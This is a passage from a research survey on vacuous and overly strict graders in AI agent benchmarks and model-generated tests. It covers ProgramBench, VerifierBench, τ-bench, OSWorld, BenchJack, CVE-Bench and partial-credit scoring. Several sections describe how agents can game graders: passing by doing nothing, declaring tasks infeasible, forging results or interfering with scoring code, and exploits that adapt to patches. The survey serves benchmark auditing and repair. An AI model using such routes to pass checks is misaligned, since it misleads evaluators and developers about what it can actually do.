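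Filtering for valid tests can reduce fault detection, though not always by much. VALTEST, a system in the survey, predicts which generated tests are valid and discards the rest. Stricter settings left a higher share of valid tests but could lower the number of faults detected, because they also discarded some useful tests. Another system, ConVerTest, raised validity by 7 to 39 percentage points and lost at most two points of fault detection.

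The filter does most harm when the reference solution is wrong. Mathews and colleagues showed that discarding tests that fail on the current code can remove the ones that expose its defects. In the `orders.csv` task, suppose the model's solution omitted the refund and wrote 250. The filter would discard a test that expects 200 but keep one that checks only that the revenue is a number.

A coverage target like the one ProgramBench's agent worked towards also encourages vacuous checks, because tests can raise coverage even without assertions. Konstantinou and colleagues also asked for coverage in their prompt and did not mention detecting faults.

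### Brittle tests and ready-made formats

Prompts that warn against brittle tests may also lead models to write these checks, though this is conjecture. A brittle test fails correct work over a detail that doesn't matter, such as the order of fields in a file. The warning is sensible, since graders that reject correct answers are a real problem. But a model can comply by checking less, and `format_only` is about as far from brittle as a grader can be. Testing this explanation would require generating graders for the same tasks with and without the warning.

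The other explanation is that parts of the instructions are easy to turn into format checks. An automatic grader needs a fixed place to find the output, so the instruction for a generated task usually states the output file's path and its fields, as TerminalWorld's instructions do. A model can turn each of those phrases directly into code. The path becomes a test that the file exists, the field names become a test for two keys, and "a number" becomes a type check. The rule about refunds is harder to turn into code, because someone has to apply it to the data first. A grader written phrase by phrase from the instruction could therefore look thorough but contain only format checks.

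### What human reviewers notice

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers catch weak assertions. They recruited 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Participants saw a series of short functions, each with an assertion about its result that GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 had written. They had to assume that the function was right, judge whether the assertion was correct, and rate how completely it captured the function's behaviour.

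Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Experience made no detectable difference. Plain-English explanations did not help either, and participants were more confident when an explanation left out part of what the assertion tested than when they had no explanation.

These figures are weaker evidence about vacuous checks than they seem. The study counts an assertion as incorrect if it fails on some valid output, so the 49% measures how well people spot assertions that are too strict. Under this definition, "the revenue is a number" is correct because no valid output fails it, and a reviewer who asks only whether an assertion is true of the right answer should approve it. The researchers also left out logically trivial assertions.

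The completeness ratings are more relevant. For correct assertions, they rose with the number of artificial bugs each assertion detects, which was measured independently, but the correlation was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kaufman and colleagues take this as a sign that programmers can tell stronger assertions from weaker ones. They can to some extent, but ratings with such a low correlation are little help in deciding whether a particular assertion is strong enough.

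One of the paper's examples shows how a check can look complete and still ignore half the cases. The function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model's assertion amounted to this:

```python
assert not result or some_pair_is_close(numbers, threshold)
```

The assertion checks for a close pair only when the function returns `True`. It accepts any `False` without checking the list, so a function that always returns `False` would pass on every list. The original was also too strict in one case. It skipped pairs of equal numbers, so it could reject a correct `True` for a list whose only close pair was two copies of the same number.

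### A dummy program against ProgramBench's tests

The most direct count of vacuous tests comes from ProgramBench, where a trivially incorrect dummy program passed an average of 18.5% of each task's tests before quality control and 3.7% after it. Yang and colleagues achieved this reduction using feedback from a linter and from running the tests on both the original program and the dummy. They then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed, which affected 24 of the 200 tasks.

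The 18.5% figure counts individual tests, and the median ProgramBench task has 770 of them. It may overstate how often models write such checks, because about a fifth of the finished benchmark's tests came from the programs' own projects, and people may have written some of the tests that the dummy passed. It may also understate the rate, because it leaves out any format-only test that the dummy fails.

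Four models then attempted the same tasks under both sets of tests: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Their pass rates were 20 to 30 percentage points lower with the improved tests, and their ranking did not change. Vacuous tests can't account for all of that drop. Let d be the share of tests that the dummy passes, and p a model's pass rate on the others. If the model also passes everything the dummy does, its overall pass rate is

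d + (1 − d)p.

Cutting d from 18.5% to 3.7% lowers this by 14.8 points if p is zero and by 7.4 points if p is 50%. Based on these averages, at least a quarter of the drop, and probably well over half, came from tests that the dummy would have failed. Some of those tests had presumably been weak rather than vacuous, passing a half-working program but not a useless one.

Yang and colleagues take the unchanged ranking as confirmation that scores dropped because the assertions were stricter, not because the tests happened to cover harder features. The ranking is only modest support for this, since harder features could also lower every model's score without changing the order. But their explanation is more likely because their linter targets weak assertions directly.

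### Tests that expect no output

A whole set of tests can also go wrong together. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming-contest problems for which other models had written the tasks, solutions and tests. They had no answer key, so they ran several candidate solutions on each test input and treated the most common output as correct. On 500 real problems with known answers, a vote among eight candidates gave the correct output for 94.7% of the tests.

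The method did worse on the generated problems. People checked a random sample of 150 tasks by hand and found wrong expected outputs in 12.7% of them. The two error rates aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts tests and the second counts tasks. Of the wrong outputs, 94% came from tasks that ask for a function with a given name and arguments but don't specify any input to read or output to print. The tests for these tasks had empty expected outputs.

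A solution to such a task defines a function but doesn't call it. If the testing system runs the solution as a program, it prints nothing, whether the function is right or wrong. Every candidate then has the same empty output, which is probably why the vote is unanimous.

These tests compare printed output, so they are vacuous for programs that print nothing. A correct function, an incorrect function and an empty file all pass. Any program that prints something fails, even if it reads the input and prints the right answer, because the test's answer key is wrong.

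Tasks that ask for a function made up about 15% of the training set, and the fault affected about 12% of the audited tasks, so it may have spoiled most tasks of this type. Before building the final training set, Wu and colleagues added a filter that rejects the pattern. The fault came from a missing format, which complicates the idea that detailed format instructions produce vacuous checks. Agreement among solutions can also hide a vacuous test, as a reference solution can, because all the solutions pass it.

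### Complete graders in VerifierBench

VerifierBench measures whole graders instead of single tests. Yin and colleagues gave an agent the instruction and environment for doing a task, but asked it to write a grader for the task instead. The agent had up to 90 minutes and could write trial submissions to test its draft. It never saw the existing grader or the hidden submissions used to score its work. The 222 tasks come from six benchmarks. Depending on the task, the grader judges which functions an agent called and with what arguments, the state that an agent's actions produced, or changes to a program's code. The researchers started with 267 tasks and dropped 45, mostly from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench, because of faults in the source material.

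The 4,993 hidden submissions include the reference solution for each task and usually several correct variants of it. Of the wrong submissions, 2,629 contain ordinary errors and 798 are attacks, which exploit gaps in the checks, fake signs of success or interfere with the grader. Nineteen models wrote graders in the same harness, the software that runs a model as an agent.

Every model's graders were worse at accepting correct work than at rejecting incorrect work. Depending on the model, they accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct work and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of incorrect work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 62.1 out of 100.

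In a typical failure, the grader imposed a condition that the task did not. In one shopping task, the grader had to recognise an order with three office items, but its keyword list omitted headphones, so it counted only two and rejected all nine correct submissions. Checking format can also make a grader too strict, not just too lax. In a task about cancelling bookings, a grader required the text of the agent's function calls to be valid JSON, which the task did not require, and rejected all seven correct submissions.

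The agents' own tests often missed these faults. For eight of the 16 such graders that Yin and colleagues examined, the agent had tested only correct submissions that the mistaken condition happened to allow. For the other eight, the agent had never gotten a correct submission to pass, but handed in the grader anyway.

#### How much wrong work the graders passed

A grader that crashed or timed out counted as neither accepting nor rejecting a submission, so the false-acceptance rates here come from the paper's counts of actual verdicts rather than its rejection rates. Of the 2,629 ordinary errors, graders written by GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly passed 35 (1.3%), and those by GPT-6 Astra passed 144 (5.5%). Those by Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most, 390 (14.8%). For attacks, the average false-acceptance rate across tasks ranged from 0.8% to 13.6%.

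The ordinary errors include 222 untouched or otherwise unfinished starting states, 999 partial solutions, 907 near misses and 501 submissions that broke something else. Yin and colleagues report these together, so there is no separate rate for null submissions or partial solutions. The totals still put an upper limit on these rates for some models. Even if all 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes had involved starting states, its graders would have passed fewer than 16% of the 222.

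The average rejection rate similarly limits the share of graders that accept everything, because each one adds a rate of zero to the average over tasks. GPT-6 Astra's average is 94.6%, so at most 5.4% of its graders can have passed every wrong submission. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the lowest average, which puts its limit at 20.8%. Its true figure must be lower, because many of its missed rejections were failures to return any verdict.

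Most false passes seem to have come from incomplete checks. One task asked for the location in a user's profile to be changed and the name and email to be left alone. Claude Opus 4.8's grader did not properly check the name and email. It passed all six correct submissions and 12 of the 18 wrong ones. The grader is weak but not vacuous, because it rejected the other six wrong ones.

### Why the measurements point in different directions

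ProgramBench suggests that models write many tests that accept nearly anything, while VerifierBench suggests that they more often write graders that reject correct work. Part of the difference comes from what each benchmark counts. When a grader requires every check to pass, the other checks may still catch an error that a vacuous one misses, but a single wrongly strict check is enough to fail correct work. If each of ten checks has an independent 5% chance of failing correct work, the grader would pass only about 60% of it. If 18.5% of checks are vacuous, the chance that three independent checks are all vacuous is 0.6%. Real faults are not independent, as the X-Coder tests show, but combining checks generally makes a grader stricter.

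The conditions also differed. ProgramBench's agent could run the original program, wrote tests one behaviour at a time and aimed for coverage. The agents in VerifierBench had no reference solution and had to give one verdict on a whole submission. GPT-5.6 Sol's VerifierBench score fell from 52.9 to 26.2 when it worked in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, instead of the common harness. The harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and reasoning settings, and the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

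The type of task matters too. Averaged over the 19 models, graders accepted 28% of correct submissions on tasks about an environment's state, 40% on code tasks and 79% on tasks about function calls. On function-call tasks, eight models were better at accepting correct submissions than at rejecting wrong ones. More reasoning could make graders for these tasks even more lenient. When GPT-6 Astra reasoned at a high setting instead of a low one, its function-call graders newly accepted 63 correct submissions and 128 wrong ones. They newly rejected only three submissions, all of them wrong.

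The largest part of the conflict comes from graders that reject every submission. In records for nine models, these graders produced 88% to 96% of wrongful rejections. They also raise the rejection rate, because a grader that fails everything also fails all the wrong work. Yin and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra in four further configurations, in which every grader returned a verdict on every submission. Their published figures are enough to calculate the error rates without the all-rejecting graders.

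| Harness and reasoning effort | Graders that reject everything, of 222 | Right work rejected: all graders | Wrong work passed: all graders | Right work rejected: other graders | Wrong work passed: other graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi, low | 75 | 36% | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Pi, high | 70 | 33% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Claude Code, low | 68 | 33% | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| Claude Code, high | 70 | 33% | 7% | 3% | 11% |

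In all four configurations, the graders left after excluding those that reject everything passed wrong work at more than twice the rate at which they rejected right work. The calculation covers one model, and the exclusion necessarily improves the acceptance of right work. But a training pipeline makes the same exclusion. Envs-FORGE, for example, requires the reference solution to pass, so it would discard a grader that rejects everything. In VerifierBench's main results, 67 of GPT-6 Astra's 222 graders rejected the reference solution itself.

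In *Tmax*, a second model judged 76.4% of first-draft graders too weak. That is much higher than any false-acceptance rate here, but it measures something different, since a grader can be too weak to enforce the correct solution and still reject most of the wrong submissions in a particular collection. The tasks in *Tmax* were also written together with their tests by one model, while VerifierBench took its tasks from existing benchmarks and kept only those whose own graders had passed an audit.

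## Benchmarks found to accept empty or trivial answers

Vacuous checks also appear in published benchmarks, including some that AI companies use to compare their models. In 2025 and 2026, auditors found tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, sending any message at all, or giving the same short reply every time. In the cases where it is known who prepared the answers or tests, it was usually people, so these cases are better evidence of how vacuous checks arise and persist than of how often models write them.

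### Requests that an agent should refuse

In τ-bench, an agent works as a customer-service representative for an airline or a shop. It talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy, and uses tools that read and change a database. Afterwards the grader compares the final database with the expected one. For some tasks it also looks for required text in the agent's replies. Let s be the final database, m the agent's messages, s\* the expected database and R the list of required texts. Then

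V(s, m) = 1 if s = s\* and m contains every text in R, and 0 otherwise.

In one of the deliberately impossible requests, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. The expected database is therefore the unchanged starting one, s₀, and R is empty, so V(s₀, m) = 1 for every m, even if the agent sends no message.

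On the airline tasks, the do-nothing agent that Zhu and colleagues ran beat an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 35%. They also ran an agent that replied with all the data in the database. It scored slightly higher than the do-nothing agent because, in a few tasks, the required text is copied directly from the database and the grader accepts any reply that contains it.

τ-bench can report reliability as pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k attempts. This measure makes the idle agent look even better, because it always behaves the same way and so gets the same score for every k. An agent with an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt would score 70% for one attempt but 34% for three, which is below the idle agent's airline score.

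Two other benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. WebArena has 812 tasks on websites, and the right answer to some of them is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the language model judging those answers accepts an empty reply. OSWorld has 369 desktop tasks, some of them infeasible, which the agent should end with the action `FAIL`. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined OSWorld with BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent searches a benchmark's code for flaws and then tries to exploit them. They found that an agent could pass 30 OSWorld tasks by returning `FAIL` without attempting them.

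| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | nothing | 38% |
| τ-bench, airline | replies with all the data | 40% |
| τ-bench, retail | nothing | 6.0% |
| τ-bench, retail | replies with all the data | 9.6% |
| WebArena | nothing | 4.4% |
| OSWorld | declares every task infeasible | 8.1% |

### Whether inaction deserves a pass

A defender of τ-bench could say that the idle agent deserved its passes, because the airline's policy forbids the refund and the agent left the database as it should be. A benchmark also needs such tasks, because without them an agent that granted every request would score well. The check does catch real mistakes. The GPT-4o agent scored lower than the idle agent, so it must have failed some tasks that the idle agent passed, presumably by changing something it should have left alone.

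The problem with this defence is that the grader also passes agents that serve the customer badly. Suppose one agent explains that the ticket is non-refundable, another never answers, and a third tells the customer that the refund is on its way but issues nothing. All three pass because they leave the database unchanged, but only the first has served the customer properly. The grader is therefore vacuous on submissions that leave the database unchanged, though not on all submissions, since it fails an agent that issues the refund.

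The defence is stronger for tasks that require only restraint. If the whole task is to leave a protected file alone, an agent that does nothing should pass. The score can still mislead, because a crashed agent would pass too. *Doc2Harness* addresses this problem with positive controls, which check that the agent's software can do the permitted version of an action. A customer-service benchmark could pair each forbidden refund with a permitted one and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly. An idle agent would then score zero, instead of the 50% it would get if the tasks counted separately.

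Zhu and colleagues classify the τ-bench fault in two ways. In their main discussion, they use it as an example of poor task validity, since an agent can pass without knowing the airline's rules. In their item-by-item assessment, they give τ-bench full marks for task validity and deduct points for outcome validity, because the expected result is trivial to produce. Both readings are defensible. Passing the agent is correct if the task is only to avoid a refund, though the task is then a poor test of ability, and incorrect if the task includes answering the customer.

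Wang and colleagues use a stricter rule in their checklist for benchmark builders, where a task is flawed if an agent that does nothing scores above zero. This rule is right for the refund tasks, but it would also rule out tasks that test only whether an agent refrains from acting. For those tasks, it is better to report the idle agent's score alongside the other agents' scores.

Patching such tasks is harder than finding them. In BenchJack's repair loop, a coding agent patches the benchmark and BenchJack then attacks it again. For OSWorld, the patch made the grader accept `FAIL` only after at least three other actions. BenchJack's next exploit waited a few times, declared failure and passed 29 tasks. The patch had restricted the form of the attempt, but the grader still didn't require a reason why the task was infeasible. Further patches brought BenchJack's success rate on OSWorld to zero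 within three rounds.

#### Grading the reply as well

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that grades what the agent tells the user. Agents do tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and Stripe. Code checks the final state of the services, and a language model compares the agent's changes with those in a reference solution. Another language-model judge compares the agent's final message with a reply written by a human annotator. This judge also grades answers to requests for information, which require no change to any database. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check that applies to the task.

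This design closes the gap in τ-bench's grader. When a user only wants information, the correct final state is the same as the starting state, so a check on the state alone would pass an agent that did nothing. The reply judge compares each reply with a reference answer, so an empty reply or a false promise should fail. The tasks also require more tool use. Every reference solution uses at least three different tools across at least two services, and the median solution makes 17 tool calls.

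Using a language model to judge replies adds a new source of error. Yang, Gun and colleagues take a majority vote of three judgments, and in their audits the result agreed with human reviewers in 92% to 100% of cases. About 300 annotators created the tasks, and a separate team of about 60 people checked them. In their own assessment, Yang, Gun and colleagues found that MultiVerse meets 28 of the 33 applicable items on Zhu and colleagues' checklist, the most of the six benchmarks they compared.

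τ-bench has successors too, and some of the work on them has gone into a different problem. According to Yang, Gun and colleagues, the developers of τ²-bench found errors by the simulated customer in 40% to 47% of conversations when they used the simulator from τ-bench. In a new set of telecom tasks, where they restricted what the customer could do, the figure was 16%.

VerifierBench offers some indirect evidence on whether τ²-bench still rewards inaction. Yin and colleagues kept a task only if its original grader failed every wrong submission in their collection, including untouched starting states. An agent that does nothing therefore probably fails the 32 τ²-bench tasks they kept, but these may not represent the rest of τ²-bench.

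### Checking only that something happened

FieldWorkArena tests whether agents can spot safety hazards and other incidents in images and videos from factories, warehouses and shops. It runs on BrowserGym, a framework for testing agents that use a web browser. Wang and colleagues cite its `validate` function as an example of a validator that ignores content. Simplified, the function amounts to this:

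```python
def validate(messages):
    if messages[-1]["role"] == "assistant":
        return 1.0
```

The function checks that the last message came from the agent but does not read its content, so an agent can answer any question with `{}` and receive 1.0. It checks less than `format_only`, which requires two fields of the right type.

*FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki and colleagues, 2025) describes 886 tasks with human-written answers. One worker wrote each answer and two others checked it. The benchmark's `validate` function does not use these answers, much like the test in the `orders.csv` example that never called `check_values`.

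The benchmark's published scores can't have come from this function, however, because it would have given 1.0 to every model that replied. Takahashi and colleagues save a log of each run and pass it to a separate program, in which a language model compares the agent's answer with the correct one. GPT-4o scored 0.35 this way and GPT-5.2 scored 0.52. `validate` may have been meant only to record that an answer had arrived, which is also what its status message reports. But BrowserGym treats the number from `validate` as the task's reward, so a developer who trained an agent on it would be rewarding any reply.

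A similar fault did inflate scores in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in websites. One of the attacks is time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts into a database query a command that makes the database pause if some condition is true. The attacker then times the response to learn whether the condition is true. The grader looked for the command `SLEEP` in the database's log. But a command can appear in a query without running, so an agent could pass by putting `SLEEP` anywhere in the query. Zhu and colleagues found that this fault overstated performance by 32.5%.

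Another CVE-Bench attack requires the agent to make the website send a request to a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether the server had received a request, but the agent was on the same network and could send one itself without attacking the website. Success rates fell by 10% after Zhu and colleagues blocked direct requests. They repaired both faults while CVE-Bench was still in development, so this is the clearest case in this section of a fault with a measured effect and a confirmed fix.

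### Missing results that count as success

The other cases involve code that handles test results, where the fault appears only when a result is missing.

MLE-bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. Each competition has its own scoring formula, which shared code calls. If the formula raises an error, the shared code catches it and returns no score. According to Wang and colleagues, later code does not treat the missing score as a failure. A file with the right columns could therefore pass the format check, crash the formula with values it can't handle, and not be logged as a failed run.

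The practical effect is uncertain. MLE-bench awards medals by comparing a score with a competition's leaderboard, so a submission can avoid the label "failed" without winning a medal. BenchJack's successful exploit, which worked on 74 of the 75 competitions, recovered the hidden answers from public data and did not rely on missing scores. Zhu and colleagues had assessed MLE-bench a year earlier and found no vulnerabilities in its implementation. Wang and colleagues' patch lets the code return no score only for a submission it has recognised as invalid. They describe their patches as "merged or proposed", so the benchmark's maintainers may not have adopted this one.

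A missing score can also distort an average. Suppose an agent wins medals in 30 of the 75 competitions and crashes the scoring formula in 15 others. Its success rate is 40%, but a program that leaves out missing scores would report 30 out of 60, or 50%. In their checklist, Wang and colleagues warn against dropping crashed tasks.

#### Skipped tests and empty reports

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work. After each attempt it runs a set of tests, and a parser, which is a program that extracts information from text, reads the results from the test output. VerifierBench started with 37 Terminal-Bench tasks and dropped all of them, 35 because the parser counted skipped tests as passes. A skipped test is one that stops early and reports neither success nor failure. Programmers use skips legitimately, for example when a test needs hardware that a machine lacks, but a test can also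 skip because the agent has done nothing:

```python
def test_summary():
    if not os.path.exists("summary.json"):
        pytest.skip("no output file")
    assert load()["total_revenue"] == 200
```

This test rejects placeholder and nearly correct answers. But if the agent leaves no file, pytest reports the test as skipped, and a parser that counts skips as passes marks the empty submission as a success. Someone who reads only the test or only the parser could miss the problem.

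An idle agent would pass fewer than 35 tasks, because all 35 share the faulty parser but the fault matters only where a test actually skips. This made no difference for VerifierBench, because Yin and colleagues needed graders they could trust as a standard. In SkillsBench, a set of 88 coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found tests that skip when the agent's output is missing. They patched about 13 tasks so that these tests fail instead.

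Wang and colleagues found that Terminal-Bench also passes a task when its parser finds no results, because the benchmark applies Python's `all()` to the parsed results, and `all()` returns `True` for empty input. `test_fields` had the same flaw, but in Terminal-Bench it is in code that every task uses.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, had the same weakness. Each task lists tests that should start passing after the agent's change and tests that should keep passing. If both lists were empty, the grader counted the issue as resolved. Wang and colleagues' patch rejects tasks where both lists are empty. Yin and colleagues also dropped three SWE-bench tasks from VerifierBench because of errors in parsing results or handling empty reports.

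One comparison in NetArena, a benchmark for managing computer networks, always passed the first time it ran. The code counted mismatches between the actual and intended configurations and compared each count with the previous one. The previous count started at infinity, so any first result looked like an improvement. The patch uses the first real count as the baseline.

### How common these faults are

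Zhu and colleagues built their checklist from problems like these. They collected 17 benchmarks that major AI companies had used or that had won awards, reviewed known faults and good practice, and wrote items on task validity, outcome validity and reporting. When they applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks, seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. One reporting item, which they derived from τ-bench, is to give the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Only GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, met this item, because its developers had reported results for a plain search engine.

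These counts cover many kinds of fault, so they can't give a rate for vacuous checks. BenchJack's counts come closer. Wang and colleagues report 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and sort them into eight classes. The class nearest to vacuous checks is "evaluation logic gaps", which includes scoring code that skips a check, passes by default, or looks only at a message's format. This class and three others contain most of the flaws. The other three cover answers the agent can access, graders that execute the agent's text as code, and graders that accept results the agent could have forged.

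Logic gaps were common but usually hard to exploit on a large scale, because each task typically needed its own exploit. Most flaws, whatever their type, affected either a single task or a whole benchmark. Wang and colleagues' summary of the flaws behind their exploits lists logic gaps for only one of the ten benchmarks, MLE-bench. Some of the 219 flaws may also be false alarms, since a coding agent recorded them before trying to exploit anything.

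BenchJack's exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, but most of them worked by interfering with the grader or forging its results, so they are not evidence of vacuous checks. The same caution applies to the team's earlier audit of eight benchmarks, which drew press attention in April 2026. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the researchers attributed those results mainly to a failure to isolate agents from the systems that grade them.

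The largest audit suggests that graders that accept too much are not the main problem in benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major issues in 25.7% of them. One of the three categories of issue includes graders that accept "trivially wrong outputs", graders that are too narrow, and wrong answer keys.

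The severity scale is more likely to capture checks that reject correct work, since it defines a major issue as one that makes a task unsolvable. A vacuous check makes a task easier, so an auditor who followed the definition closely might not count it as major. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on the second version of Terminal-Bench. It would have fallen if most of those tasks had been too easy to pass. Similarly, on VerifierBench, models' graders rejected correct work more often than they passed incorrect work.

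### What the cases show about model-written graders

People were heavily involved in making several of these benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues note that τ-bench's developers checked its expected results by hand. Workers wrote and reviewed FieldWorkArena's answers, and domain experts contributed tasks to Terminal-Bench. Some of the programmers may have used coding assistants, but human involvement did not prevent the faults.

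These results don't show whether people or models write vacuous checks more often. The table above gives the percentage of tasks that a trivial agent passes, while ProgramBench's 18.5% is the percentage of individual tests that a dummy program passes. A fair comparison would have people and models write graders for the same tasks, then test both sets of graders on the same wrong submissions.

These cases show that a task's own tests are only part of its grader. In MLE-bench, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the fault was in shared code that collects results or turns them into a verdict. A project that generates thousands of tasks with a model may run them all through similar code. Even if the model wrote a test that compares the revenue with 200 and correctly skips the comparison when the file is missing, an agent that did nothing would still pass if the parser counted the skip as a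 success.

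## Partial credit: when format items carry the score

Graders for long tasks often return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail. Such a grader checks a list of items, marks each one, and adds up the marks by weight:

S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ,

where cᵢ is the mark for item i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. Adding checks makes a grader stricter if all of them must pass, but in a weighted sum each extra item takes weight from the others, so a long list of format checks can leave the content with almost no influence.

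Suppose an agent must turn `orders.csv` into a sales report. The report is a spreadsheet with fixed columns and headings, and it must contain four values: the total revenue (200), the top customer (Ana), the amount refunded (50) and the number of paid orders (2). The grader awards 0.2 if the file exists, 0.3 for the right columns (the schema), 0.3 for the headings and 0.2 for the content (0.05 per correct value). A blank template, with the columns and headings but no values, scores 0.8. A near miss, with a revenue of 250 and everything else right, scores 0.95.

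This grader tests content, and it ranks the three reports in the right order. But whatever its figures are, every well-formed report scores at least F, the total weight of the format items. Here F is 0.8. If a developer passes every report that scores at or above a threshold t, the grader is vacuous on well-formed reports whenever t ≤ F. A threshold of 0.9 would fail the blank template but still pass the report with the wrong revenue, because a single wrong item fails a report only if that item's weight is above 1 − t.

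Heavier weights for important items help up to a point. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, uses deliberately uneven weights, with the largest on safety checks, so that routine sub-tasks can't make up for an unsafe action. But the weights have to add up to 1. With a threshold of 0.9, no more than nine items can each be heavy enough to fail a report on their own, and many graders have far more items than that. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria. In one category, those that its designers rated highly important carry between 1.03% and 2.94% of the final score.

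### One wrong number in 38 documents

Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, tested how model-written graders of this kind score work that contains a serious error. In *Who Grades the Graders?* (September 2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues used coding models to generate 603 graders, all of which gave the reference answers a score of 1.0. For 38 office tasks in fields such as finance, law and engineering, they then corrupted the most important number in the finished document with an error that would make the document useless in practice.

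None of the 38 graders failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five gave it 1.0, and the other 13 marked an item wrong but lowered the total by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

The 25 graders had no check that responded to the number, so changing their weights would not have helped. The 13 graders had a working check, but its weight was too small. If the corruption affected a single item in each document, the drops equal the items' weights. With equally weighted items, a drop of 10.7% corresponds to about one item in nine, and a drop of 0.4% to one in 250.

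These graders did much worse than those in VerifierBench, where even the most lenient model's graders passed only 14.8% of ordinary errors. Weighted scoring explains part of the gap. If Scale's graders had required every item to pass, the 13 would have failed their documents, but 25 of the 38 (66%) would still have passed theirs. The errors were also harder to catch, because Scale changed one number in an otherwise perfect document, while VerifierBench's wrong submissions include unfinished work.

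The study is small, and its tasks came from Scale's own training dataset. Shi and colleagues don't say how they chose the 38 tasks, which coding models wrote the graders or what the weights were. If the 38 were a random sample of Scale's graders, a result of zero would suggest that fewer than about 8% of Scale's graders would fail such a document. We can't infer a rate for anyone else's graders from it. Scale also has a commercial interest, since the post promotes Scale's method of building graders, although Scale generated the faulty graders itself.

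#### Blank templates and unedited files

Shi and colleagues also report that agents could submit blank templates or unedited original files and score over 80%. They blame weak existence checks and scoring that gives credit for what was already there at the start. They don't say how many graders had this fault.

Editing tasks are especially vulnerable to unearned partial credit, because the original file already has the right name, format and headings. In the easier tasks of OfficeEditBench, a benchmark for editing office documents, the grader gives 10 points for a readable file, 10 for its structure, 10 for leaving other content alone and 70 for the requested edit. An agent that changes nothing could therefore get 30 points. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which introduces the benchmark, uses these scores only for diagnosis and accepts a document only if it passes every required check.

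Repeated items can also distort the weights. One of Scale's tasks required a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck, and its grader scored the same figures in all three, so an agent earned credit several times for one answer. Shi and colleagues merged the repeated items.

### Hard gates

A hard gate is a condition that a submission must meet before any other credit counts. Let G be 1 if the core fact is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score becomes

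S = G × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ).

Shi and colleagues recommend such gates for facts like a document's headline number. In the sales report, the natural gate checks that the revenue equals 200. A softer rule caps the score, instead of setting it to zero, when the core fact is wrong. The table applies both rules to the same reports, with a cap of 0.6.

| Submission | Weighted sum | Gate on revenue | Cap if revenue is wrong |
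|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank template | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Revenue wrong, all else right | 0.95 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Amount refunded wrong, all else right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Correct report | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate corrects the scores for both the blank template and the report with the wrong revenue. The cap puts both scores clearly below that of a correct report, but it still gives the template 0.6 and no longer distinguishes it from a nearly finished report.

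*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses both gates and caps in a benchmark of 100 programming tasks written by engineers. A gate sets a run's score to zero if, for example, the agent has altered the project's own tests, and a cap limits the score if the change lacks an essential property. Across 3,495 runs, caps lowered 7.8% of the scores and gates set 2.3% to zero. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher, but the models' ranking would have stayed the same.

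Before release, Vrdoljak and colleagues also require that the untouched project and a change containing only comments fail every item. A similar rule for the sales report would require a blank template to fail every item, which would rule out separate credit for the file, the columns and the headings. The grader could still require all three before it reads the report, then give 0.25 for each of the four correct figures. The blank template would then score zero and the report with the wrong revenue 0.75, even without a gate on the revenue.

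A faulty check on the amount refunded would take 0.05 from a correct report, but the same fault in a gate would reduce the report's score to zero. This is a real risk with model-written graders, which often rejected correct work in VerifierBench. A gate can also be vacuous, for example if it tests only that the revenue is a number. And a gate needs a check that works, so gates built from the existing items could have repaired at most 13 of Scale's 38 graders.

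### The case for partial credit

Pass/fail grading doesn't let passed items offset errors, but it gives the same zero to an agent that did nothing and one that missed the last of thirty steps. This matters most on long tasks, where few attempts succeed completely. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that 62.8% of 782 runs by 17 models made some progress without finishing. Ten of the models completed no tasks, so pass/fail scores could not have ranked them against each other.

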